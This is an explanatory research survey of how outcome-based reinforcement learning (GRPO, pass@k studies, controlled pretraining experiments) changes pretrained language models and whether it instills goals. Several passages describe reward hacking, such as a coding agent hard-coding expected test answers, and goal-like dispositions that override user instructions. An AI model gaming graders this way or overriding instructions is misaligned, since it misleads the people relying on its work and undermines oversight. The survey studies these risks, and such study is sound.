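# How deeply outcome-based reinforcement learning instills long-horizon goals in pretrained language models

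## Outcome rewards, pretrained models and what counts as a goal

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, including programs and arguments, but developers have not yet rewarded it for completing tasks. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the result of an attempt.

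A model's attempt at a task can be very long. *FrontierSmith* (2026), a paper on generating programming problems, reports that three commercial coding agents each averaged more than 100 turns and three million tokens per task on the open-ended benchmark ALE-bench. An outcome reward for such a run would be a single number. Researchers disagree about what so little feedback does to a pretrained model. Some think it can only make existing behaviors more frequent. Others think it selects multi-step strategies that the model did not have before, including ways of cheating, and that training may leave the model with something like goals.

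### One attempt, one score

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to repair real Python projects. Each task starts with a snapshot of a project's code and a written description of a fault. The model writes a command, often after some reasoning, and a sandboxed computer runs it and returns the output. The model may take dozens more steps, searching files, replacing lines and reading error messages. When it issues the "submit" command, a test suite runs on the changed code. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails.

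The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. In this example, the output is the next command, and its probability depends on all earlier commands and their results. A trajectory is one complete attempt, with all its reasoning, tool calls and results. An episode is the activity that a single reward covers. Here it runs from the fault description to "submit", so episode and trajectory coincide, but a developer could also give one score to a job that spans several sessions. The grader is whatever assigns the score, here the test suite.

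The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, and Golubev and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories before starting reinforcement learning, mainly because it kept writing badly formatted commands. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek made without such steps by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Any claim about what the reward added depends on which model one treats as the base.

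In practice, few rewards depend only on whether an attempt passes or fails. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty when an attempt takes too many steps, and *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes another coding agent, scales the reward differently when an attempt runs out of time or tokens before the agent submits. Both still count as outcome rewards here because neither scores the quality of individual steps.

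A test suite also checks only what its writers thought to check, so an agent can pass a weak suite by hard-coding the expected answers without repairing anything. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It differs from reward-seeking, which means choosing actions based on what the model believes the grader rewards. An agent could hard-code answers out of habit, with no representation of a grader, and so engage in reward hacking without reward-seeking.

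### From scores to updates

A score of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by sampling a group of attempts at the same task and scoring each against the others. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model makes eight attempts to fix one bug and two pass the tests, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This uses the population standard deviation, which *TreeAdv* (2026) writes out; software that divides by seven instead of eight gets +1.62 and −0.54.)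 A success gets a larger value when fewer attempts pass. If only one had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38.

GRPO then gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of each token in a successful attempt, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of each token in a failed one. The update uses only tokens the model produced, so *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks out the text that the computer returned.

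Credit is the share of a reward that training assigns to each step or token, and this scheme assigns it crudely. If a successful attempt spent twenty steps searching the wrong directory before it found the fault, all twenty get +1.73. If a failed attempt found the right file at once and then botched the edit, the good search gets −0.58 along with the bad edit. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes these two errors as the natural result of passing the final reward back to all steps. Repetition reduces them. If all eight attempts open with the same command, it receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which cancel so long as training weights all tokens equally. Over many groups, training favors steps that occur more often in successes than in failures, but a step can have that correlation without having helped.

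Developers could instead score each reasoning step. DeepSeekMath did this with a second model and got better results on mathematics than with outcome scores alone. But for R1-Zero, DeepSeek used fixed rules that check the answer and its format. It avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. So developers accept a crude outcome reward partly because it is harder to game.

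GRPO also needs the attempts in a group to earn different rewards. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Pu and colleagues give the chance of a mixed group, one with both passes and failures, as 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the group size. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts is mixed only 34% of the time, and a group of 32 is mixed 81% of the time.

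Many training objectives also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, often the base model. The distance is measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A change in behavior then improves the objective only if it adds more reward than penalty, which in theory fixes an exact trade-off between reward and distance. How strongly the penalty constrains the policy depends on its settings. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04, while R1-Zero used 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the reference moved along with the policy. Pu and colleagues kept the base model as their reference throughout, and they note that some recent recipes drop the penalty.

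### What a higher score can mean

Researchers usually measure what a model can do, rather than what it mostly does, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For the bug above, with two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.25. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, 15 of which include neither success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

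A model can solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' test problems with a single sample and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem that they print, a single sample succeeded with probability 0.005, so a group of eight attempts would contain a success about 4% of the time, and a group of a hundred about 39%. A solution this rare hardly shows in ordinary use but still lies within the model's effective support, meaning the set of behaviors it produces often enough to be found with a feasible number of samples. The boundary depends on how many samples are feasible, but a behavior with probability one in a billion is absent for every practical purpose.

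Reweighting means changing how often existing behaviors occur without adding new ones, and pass@k is the common tool for detecting it. For the coding agent trained by Golubev and colleagues, the result depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the fine-tuned model from which they began reinforcement learning had a pass@1 of 20.5% and a pass@10 of 43.0%. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the figures were 35.7% and 54.6%. One attempt by the trained model solved fewer faults than ten attempts by the fine-tuned model, which looks like reweighting. But one attempt by the trained model solved more than ten attempts by the original Qwen model, whose pass@10 was 31.0%. The rise in pass@10 from 43.0% to 54.6% doesn't show that reinforcement learning added new behaviors, because ten samples would usually miss any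 solution that the earlier model produced once in two hundred tries.

The argument over such numbers involves three questions that writers often conflate. Did the reward add capability, so that the model solves problems it could not feasibly solve before? Did it add strategies, meaning new ways of combining steps, such as writing a script that reproduces a fault, repairing the code and running the script again? And did it add goals, so that the model's behavior is now directed at some outcome?

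Gains in capability, new strategies and new goals don't always occur together. Training that only stops a model from writing malformed commands will raise its score without giving it a new strategy. An agent that learns hard-coding has gained a strategy but can't repair any more bugs than before. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers came to include more checking and backtracking. These results are evidence about its capability and strategies, but they don't establish whether it has any goals.

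Measurements also show that a model can have a capability without fully using it toward a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the degree to which a model uses its capabilities toward the goal it was given. A value of 0 means that it does no better than random action, and 1 means that it does as well as its measured abilities allow. In their tests, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only noisily. Most models scored below 1. Models that took many measurements when finding a block's height was the whole task often took too few when it was the first step of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

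*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether reinforcement learning only reweights behaviors the base model already has. Answering it would not settle how goal-directed the trained model is. Training might take a goal-directed way of working that is rare in the base model and make it common, which would add nothing new but still produce a strongly goal-directed model. It could also build a long, novel routine that the model runs by rote.

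### The marks of a goal-like disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as opening every answer with a compliment or working until the tests pass. It is goal-like to the extent that it holds across settings, finds new means when something blocks the old ones, and overrides conflicting instructions. If the coding agent's tendency to get tests to pass is goal-like, we should expect it to appear in unfamiliar projects and programming languages. We should also expect the agent to look for another way to run the tests when the usual command is broken, and to be inclined to make a failing test pass even if a user says to leave it alone.

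The second of these marks has the longest history. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, take from the psychologist William James the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and they look for persistence and plasticity even in groups of cells. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents causally, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse fits this definition because it will turn the other way once it learns that the cheese has moved. A rock that happens to fit a pipe does not, even if it blocks the water completely, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

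On Kenton and colleagues' account, most policies produced by reinforcement learning are not agents, because they would not adapt if their actions began to have different effects. A thermostat, similarly, does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. The training process does count as an agent, since different rewards would have produced a different policy. Language models complicate this conclusion because they can read about a change in their situation and respond to it without retraining. It is still unclear how much of the training process's sensitivity to outcomes the policy acquires.

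Animal psychologists have a direct test for whether an action is goal-directed. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavored drink, and the experimenters then let them fill up on that drink before giving them the lever again. Mice with limited training pressed less, as expected if they had been pressing to get the drink. Habitual pressing continues even when the drink has lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action will look like a habit if the experimenter fails to make the outcome truly worthless. This warning also applies to tests of language models.

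A model's behavior can mix goal pursuit with habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Its pursuit of the goal square looks goal-like on the first two marks, but its movement toward the key looks more like a habit triggered by seeing keys. Arghal and colleagues caution against relying on behavior alone, because failure may reflect a lack of ability, and a system with other aims might behave well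 when that serves them.

The maze also shows why conflicting instructions belong on the list. The prompt included the model's destination and an explanation of the key and the door. An obedient model can pursue a goal from its prompt across many settings and around many obstacles, then drop it when given a different one. A disposition that overrides the prompt must have another source, most likely training, though the test doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

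A separate property, called robustness here, is whether a disposition survives later training. It matters most for safety training, the later training meant to make a model honest, harmless and obedient to its developer's rules. Even a habit can be robust, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also happened to favor metaphors with goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

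This habit was durable and spread well beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded, but it had little else in common with a goal. OpenAI reports no case of a model steering a conversation around an obstacle to mention a goblin. Its stopgap in the coding tool Codex was an instruction in the prompt, which would be a poor remedy for a tendency that overrides instructions. The habit also lasted partly because later training reinforced it, since OpenAI found many goblins in the data on which it had fine-tuned GPT-5.5. The reverse combination is just as conceivable. A model might pursue passing tests with great resourcefulness, against explicit orders, and lose the tendency after a brief round of safety training.

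## The case that outcome reward only reweights pretrained behavior

An outcome reward can only reinforce something the model has already written. GRPO provides no learning signal on a task where every attempt fails, so a correct solution has to turn up by chance before training can make it more common. People who hold the reweighting view think outcome-based reinforcement learning consists almost entirely of making the model produce good solutions from pretraining more often. They also argue that one score per attempt carries little information, but their main evidence comes from giving the base model more attempts.

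### More attempts for the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving both the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt each, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved as many, and usually more. The paper was a runner-up for the NeurIPS best paper award, and a lot of later work responds to it.

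In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to about 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems. The trained model almost certainly solves the first but has only a 23% chance of solving the second, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%. In this example, training makes one solution the base model could already find more reliable and makes a rarer one much less likely.

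The lists of solved problems are consistent with reweighting. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, one base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's total, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases on AIME 2024, at least one attempt contained a valid derivation.

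They also tested several simpler explanations for the narrowing. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The narrowing appeared without any KL penalty, and adding a small one made pass@128 worse. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss. The test can detect expansion, because a model of the same size trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) beat its base model at every number of attempts.

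Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. These answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. But the test used only two problems, and an average can hide a rare step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model would raise perplexity by only about 1.4%, while making the whole answer a million times less likely.

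Reinforcement learning has found new strategies in games such as Go, but Yue and colleagues argue that it might not do so in language models because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. Pretraining makes the search manageable by steering the model toward sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to what it already knows. Most samples far from that are nonsense and earn no reward.

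### Problems gained and lost

Averages can hide differences in which problems the two models solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the models' effective support by sorting problems according to whether both models, only one or neither produced a verified success, usually with thousands of samples allowed per problem.

One of the models studied was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had unusually long reinforcement learning. It and its base model both solved 2,388 problems. The trained model alone solved 48, the base model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. Overall, all eight trained models lost the ability to solve more problems than they gained, though sometimes barely. One that also reads images lost four and gained three.

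Training can greatly improve a model's accuracy in one attempt without increasing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, an earlier ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for its base model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, against 40% for the base model. But on three kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

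Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same data in two ways, by imitation of worked solutions and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning version solved 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the imitation version. With 256 attempts per problem, the reinforcement learning version solved 55.2%, the imitation version 66.9% and the base model 63.2%. Further training on that data therefore did not have to reduce coverage.

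### The overtraining objection

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means outcome rewards that a program can check.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

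pass@256 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶

When the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p = 1/8, pass@256 is 1 to more than fourteen decimal places. Once one attempt in a group of eight has succeeded, further training on that problem therefore has almost no room to raise pass@256. It can still concentrate the model's output on a few solutions, which may make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. Most updates in standard training come from problems the model has already solved at least once, so pass@256 will tend to fall even if the model is also learning to solve new problems.

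Their own run shows this waste. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Similarly, in the table above, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

The trained model did solve some of the 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Also given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 70 of them at least once at epoch 2 and 38 at epoch 20. By epoch 20, it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could.

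The evidence for most of these gains is weak, since 43 of the 70 had exactly one correct attempt. If an unchanged model succeeds once in 512 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the success falls in the second 256, which would look like a gain. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that luck becomes an unlikely explanation, at the usual 5% level, with five or more successes. Three of the 70 gains had that many. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

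They also tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two hard benchmarks, which is their best evidence that reward can extend a model's abilities. But if a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all of the first eight. The model may therefore have already been able to solve many of the training problems occasionally. And since standard GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts fail, they used a rule that penalized every failed attempt. The model never saw a rewarded solution on these problems, so it may have become better at reaching rare solutions simply because it stopped repeating common mistakes.

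The overtraining objection defeats the simple argument that lower coverage proves training added no new ability. It leaves open how much ability training added, which is hard to settle with pass@k. If the base model solves a problem by valid reasoning within k attempts, the solution was within its reach. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that a solution was out of reach. At 95% confidence, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1.2% after 256 failures, or about 0.04% after 8,192.

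Pass@k also doesn't measure how a model solves a problem, so a trained model would get no credit for solving an old problem in a new way. Controlled studies that track the method do report new strategies. Finally, most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of multi-turn interaction may be one reason they found no expansion. A coding agent that reads an error message gets information that was not in its first prompt, so their results may not apply to such agents.

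### What twenty released models gained

In *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 27, 2026), Yang breaks down the gain in pass@1 and relies less on large numbers of attempts. Yang compared twenty released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with its own starting model before reinforcement learning. The models had eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem. All twenty starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering.

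Such models work under a token limit, and an attempt that hits the limit before giving an answer scores zero. A higher score may therefore mean only that the model has learned to answer in time. Yang splits each gain accordingly:

gain in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

The gain in score can be split into finishing, the part due to completing more attempts within the limit, and reliability, the part due to getting a larger share of completed attempts right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, finishing accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.75, or 22.5 points, and reliability for 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.70), or 3 points.

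Reach concerns problems that the base model could not solve, meaning it finished all eight attempts and got each one wrong. Yang takes the trained model's success on those problems, subtracts the base model's success on problems that the trained model failed in the same way, and averages over the whole test set. The subtraction is needed because a model can fail all eight attempts by bad luck, which happens 43% of the time when it has a 10% chance of success per attempt.

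At tight token limits of about 4,000 or 8,000, finishing accounted for 82% of the total change. Much of that gain disappeared when the base model had more tokens. On the problems where training had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the base model's score rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the trained model's original 68%. At 8,000 tokens, the base model closed most of the gap.

Yang also tested each of the twenty models at the token limit used in its training. For sixteen of them, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at that limit. Reliability rose in all sixteen, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2. For the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all twenty models on the main physics set and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

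Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more samples per case from the base model, which solved 87. Among the 34 it still missed, the difference disappeared in 22 when both models tried again. In nine others, the base model's answer was wrong only in form, such as giving an option letter, and the last three were real differences in physics. Yang read the other 23 cases without drawing new samples and found two more real differences, for a total of five in 144, or 3.5%.

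The trained models might still use new methods on problems the base model could already solve. To test this, Yang took 40 problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared right and wrong solutions and identified the step that made the difference. On 12 of the problems, the solutions differed only in answer form or grading. The other 28 yielded 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the base model's samples. In 17 cases, the base model's wrong solutions stated the step but failed to carry it through. Training had mostly made the models better at using steps the base model could already produce.

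Yang found a similar result in a separate training run on an eight-billion-parameter model. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the model's success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems didn't change. Yang also supplied the missing physics through hints and a teacher's solutions, but could not show that this helped on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

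Of the studies discussed here, Yang's supports the reweighting view best because it covers the steps as well as the scores. But its definition of reach is strict. About a tenth of the gain for most models, and a third for those with tight limits, came on problems that the base model never solved but didn't always finish. Yang counts this gain as changed behavior, not reach. Counting it as reach would raise the figure to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, the same long-trained model that Wu and colleagues studied, but leave the others below 2 points. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five confirmed cases. Four of the five largest models had more reach than any smaller one, partly because of how the grader treated answer formats. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with scale.

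### Choosing among known strategies

Researchers rarely know what data a released model was pretrained on, so they can't easily tell where a behavior amplified by reinforcement learning came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included worked solutions in distinct formats, some as short programs and others as prose. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems then pushed each model toward a single format, usually within the first pass through the problems.

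Reinforcement learning did not always favor the format that was most common or most accurate at the start. One model began with 28% of its answers in a format called TinyGSM and 62% in another, but soon wrote almost all of them in TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the second format in pretraining, the model started from similar proportions but converged on the second format. Its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate, so its final accuracy was lower. Both runs used the same reward, so the pretraining mixture determined which behavior the reward amplified. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats.

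Format is a fairly superficial behavior. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran a similar test with problem-solving methods. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled symbols for the numbers, so that a pretrained model could not just rely on familiar sums. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the operations and the result and had to find the starting number. A model can work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind, or undo them from last to first, which suits the second.

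The researchers taught one model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both, with the method assigned at random. They then applied GRPO with outcome rewards on longer problems. The forward-only model barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The backward-only model rose from 24.5% to 50.8%, with all of the gain coming from problems that suited its method. The model taught both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

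The third model could already use the backward method before the reward training, but half the time it applied the method to the wrong problems. Within about 40 training steps it learned to match method to problem, and then it became more accurate at carrying out each method. Its accuracy at finding the starting number rose from 27.1% to 94.1% without its learning a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the growth of backtracking in models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero could have a similar cause. If backtracking suits the training problems, a model that learns when to use it will use it more.

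The researchers saw no new method emerge in their experiments. Reinforcement learning could extend a model's skill at chaining problems, but only if the model had already seen short chains. These results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one artificial task, and the researchers acknowledge reports of new abilities from longer training on harder problems. What counts as new is also debatable. The model already had both methods, but it previously lacked the useful skill of knowing which one fits which problem.

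### From capabilities to goals

These papers measure reasoning and make no claims about trained goals, but the reweighting view extends naturally to goals. If reward can only make existing behaviors more frequent, then any goal a trained model pursues must come from ways of acting it learned in pretraining. A coding agent that cheats on a test suite would be repeating a trick from its pretraining text because that trick had been rewarded. Its long-horizon dispositions might then be combinations of habits it already had. Developers could find the bad habits in advance by sampling the base model, and later training could make them rare again.

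The capability data support the first step of this argument better than the rest. They suggest that in mathematics and physics, the base model could already do most of what the trained model does. But a disposition depends on what a model usually does, which pass@k at large k doesn't measure. A base model that hard-codes test answers once in a thousand attempts and a trained model that does so nine times in ten would look almost the same at k = 10,000, though they would be very different to work with. Sampling the base model could reveal the trick without revealing that the reward will favor it, and Zhao and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to predict which behavior will be favored, even when the whole pretraining mixture is known.

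A model that learned no new methods could also still have acquired a goal. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to use whichever of two methods got the right answer. With only two kinds of problem, it may have learned only to match certain wording to a certain method. If a model learned to do the same across thousands of varied tasks, its choices might depend on what would pass the grader, which would be much closer to a goal. None of these experiments blocked a model's usual method to see whether it would look for another, or told it to stop pursuing the right answer.

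The claim that later training could easily reverse such dispositions is also untested here, and some of the evidence suggests that reversal could be hard. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning made some of the base model's solutions so rare that they did not appear in thousands of samples. If training can suppress alternatives that thoroughly, a later round of outcome-based training may have few of them left to reward.

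## The case that outcome reward produces new multi-step strategies

A model that never writes a long solution in full may still occasionally write each of its steps. People who think outcome reward can produce new strategies accept that training reinforces only what the model has sampled. But they argue that it can strengthen these useful steps one at a time, until the model has a new procedure. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled all of the pretraining data, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study.

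### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on strings of letters. Their grammar had 20 letters, each with one to three replacement strings of its own. The model could expand a letter into one of its strings or contract a string back into its letter. The pretraining data were chains of 5 to 50 such steps, chosen at random and not aimed at any particular result.

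The reinforcement learning task gave the model a goal, which was to contract a word back to the single letter the researchers had expanded it from. If b expands to "sqjg" and s to "bb", for example, then "bbqjg" contracts first to "sqjg" and then to b. The reward was 1 if the attempt had the right format, each step began where the last one ended, and the final letter was correct, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps followed the grammar.

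Attempts could be at most 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but it is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. Above difficulty 1, the model therefore has to find a way to skip steps.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. It failed all 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 5,500. After GRPO training on problems no harder than difficulty 3, the model could solve problems at both of those levels within 16 attempts.

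Since the researchers knew every rule, they could see how the model did it. Some of its steps were macro contractions, which combine several successive contractions into one step. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", a macro goes straight from "bae" to "a". Others were parallel contractions, which carry out separate contractions at the same time. Early in training, successful attempts consisted mostly of ordinary contractions. Macros began to increase around training step 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's answers were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of procedures and no longer depended on finding them by chance.

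The pretraining data contained no macros or parallel contractions, but the model could easily find them by chance. During training it chose each token from the five with the highest probability, so every token of a new shortcut was already among the top five when the shortcut first appeared. That requirement is fairly loose when there are only 20 letters. Finding a useful shortcut by chance is probably much harder in ordinary text or code.

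### How evenly spread credit finds useful steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can pick out useful steps only by comparing attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues derive how this works for any feature an attempt may have, such as a particular macro.

Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, which gives

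advantage of each success = √((G − n)/n)

advantage of each failure = −√(n/(G − n))

If the feature appears in k₊ successes and k₋ failures, the advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

k₊√((G − n)/n) − k₋√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

The square root on the right is the same for every feature in the group, so only the bracket differs between features. The bracket is a feature's share among successes minus its share among failures. Training makes a feature more common if this difference is positive and less common if it is negative.

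With eight attempts and two successes, the square root is √12, or about 3.46:

| Where the step appears | Share of successes | Share of failures | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both successes, two failures | 1 | 1/3 | +2.31 |
| One success, no failures | 1/2 | 0 | +1.73 |
| All eight attempts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One success, four failures | 1/2 | 2/3 | −0.58 |

The comparison within a single group is noisy. For a useless step that appears at random in half of all attempts, the two shares will typically differ by about 0.41, in either direction. Averaged over a hundred such groups, the difference shrinks to about 0.04, while a step that helps keeps its advantage. The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and some details of the update, so it predicts the direction of the push better than its size.

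Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning ignores how common a feature is among failures, so it would reinforce the step in the last row of the table, a step that GRPO discourages. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then leveled off, while GRPO kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems. Both methods led the model to try rewrites outside the original rules, but a large share of these were invalid after rejection fine-tuning, and few were after GRPO.

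Invalid rewrites became rare under GRPO because they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, although the reward never penalized them directly. GRPO would likewise have made an invalid rewrite more common if it reliably led to the right letter.

### What pretraining has to supply

The shortcuts emerged in only some pretrained models. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favored contractions over expansions. Models that had seen few contractions never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. Favoring contractions also made them more likely to occur several times in a row, so the researchers pretrained a control model on data with as many contractions as one of the successful models had seen, but fewer consecutive ones. The control also failed to develop the shortcuts reliably, so the model needed to have seen contractions in sequence.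 Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly found that reward could lengthen a model's chains of operations only if the model had already learned short ones.

Pretraining data also mattered in ordinary mathematics. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text increased the gains from reinforcement learning far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

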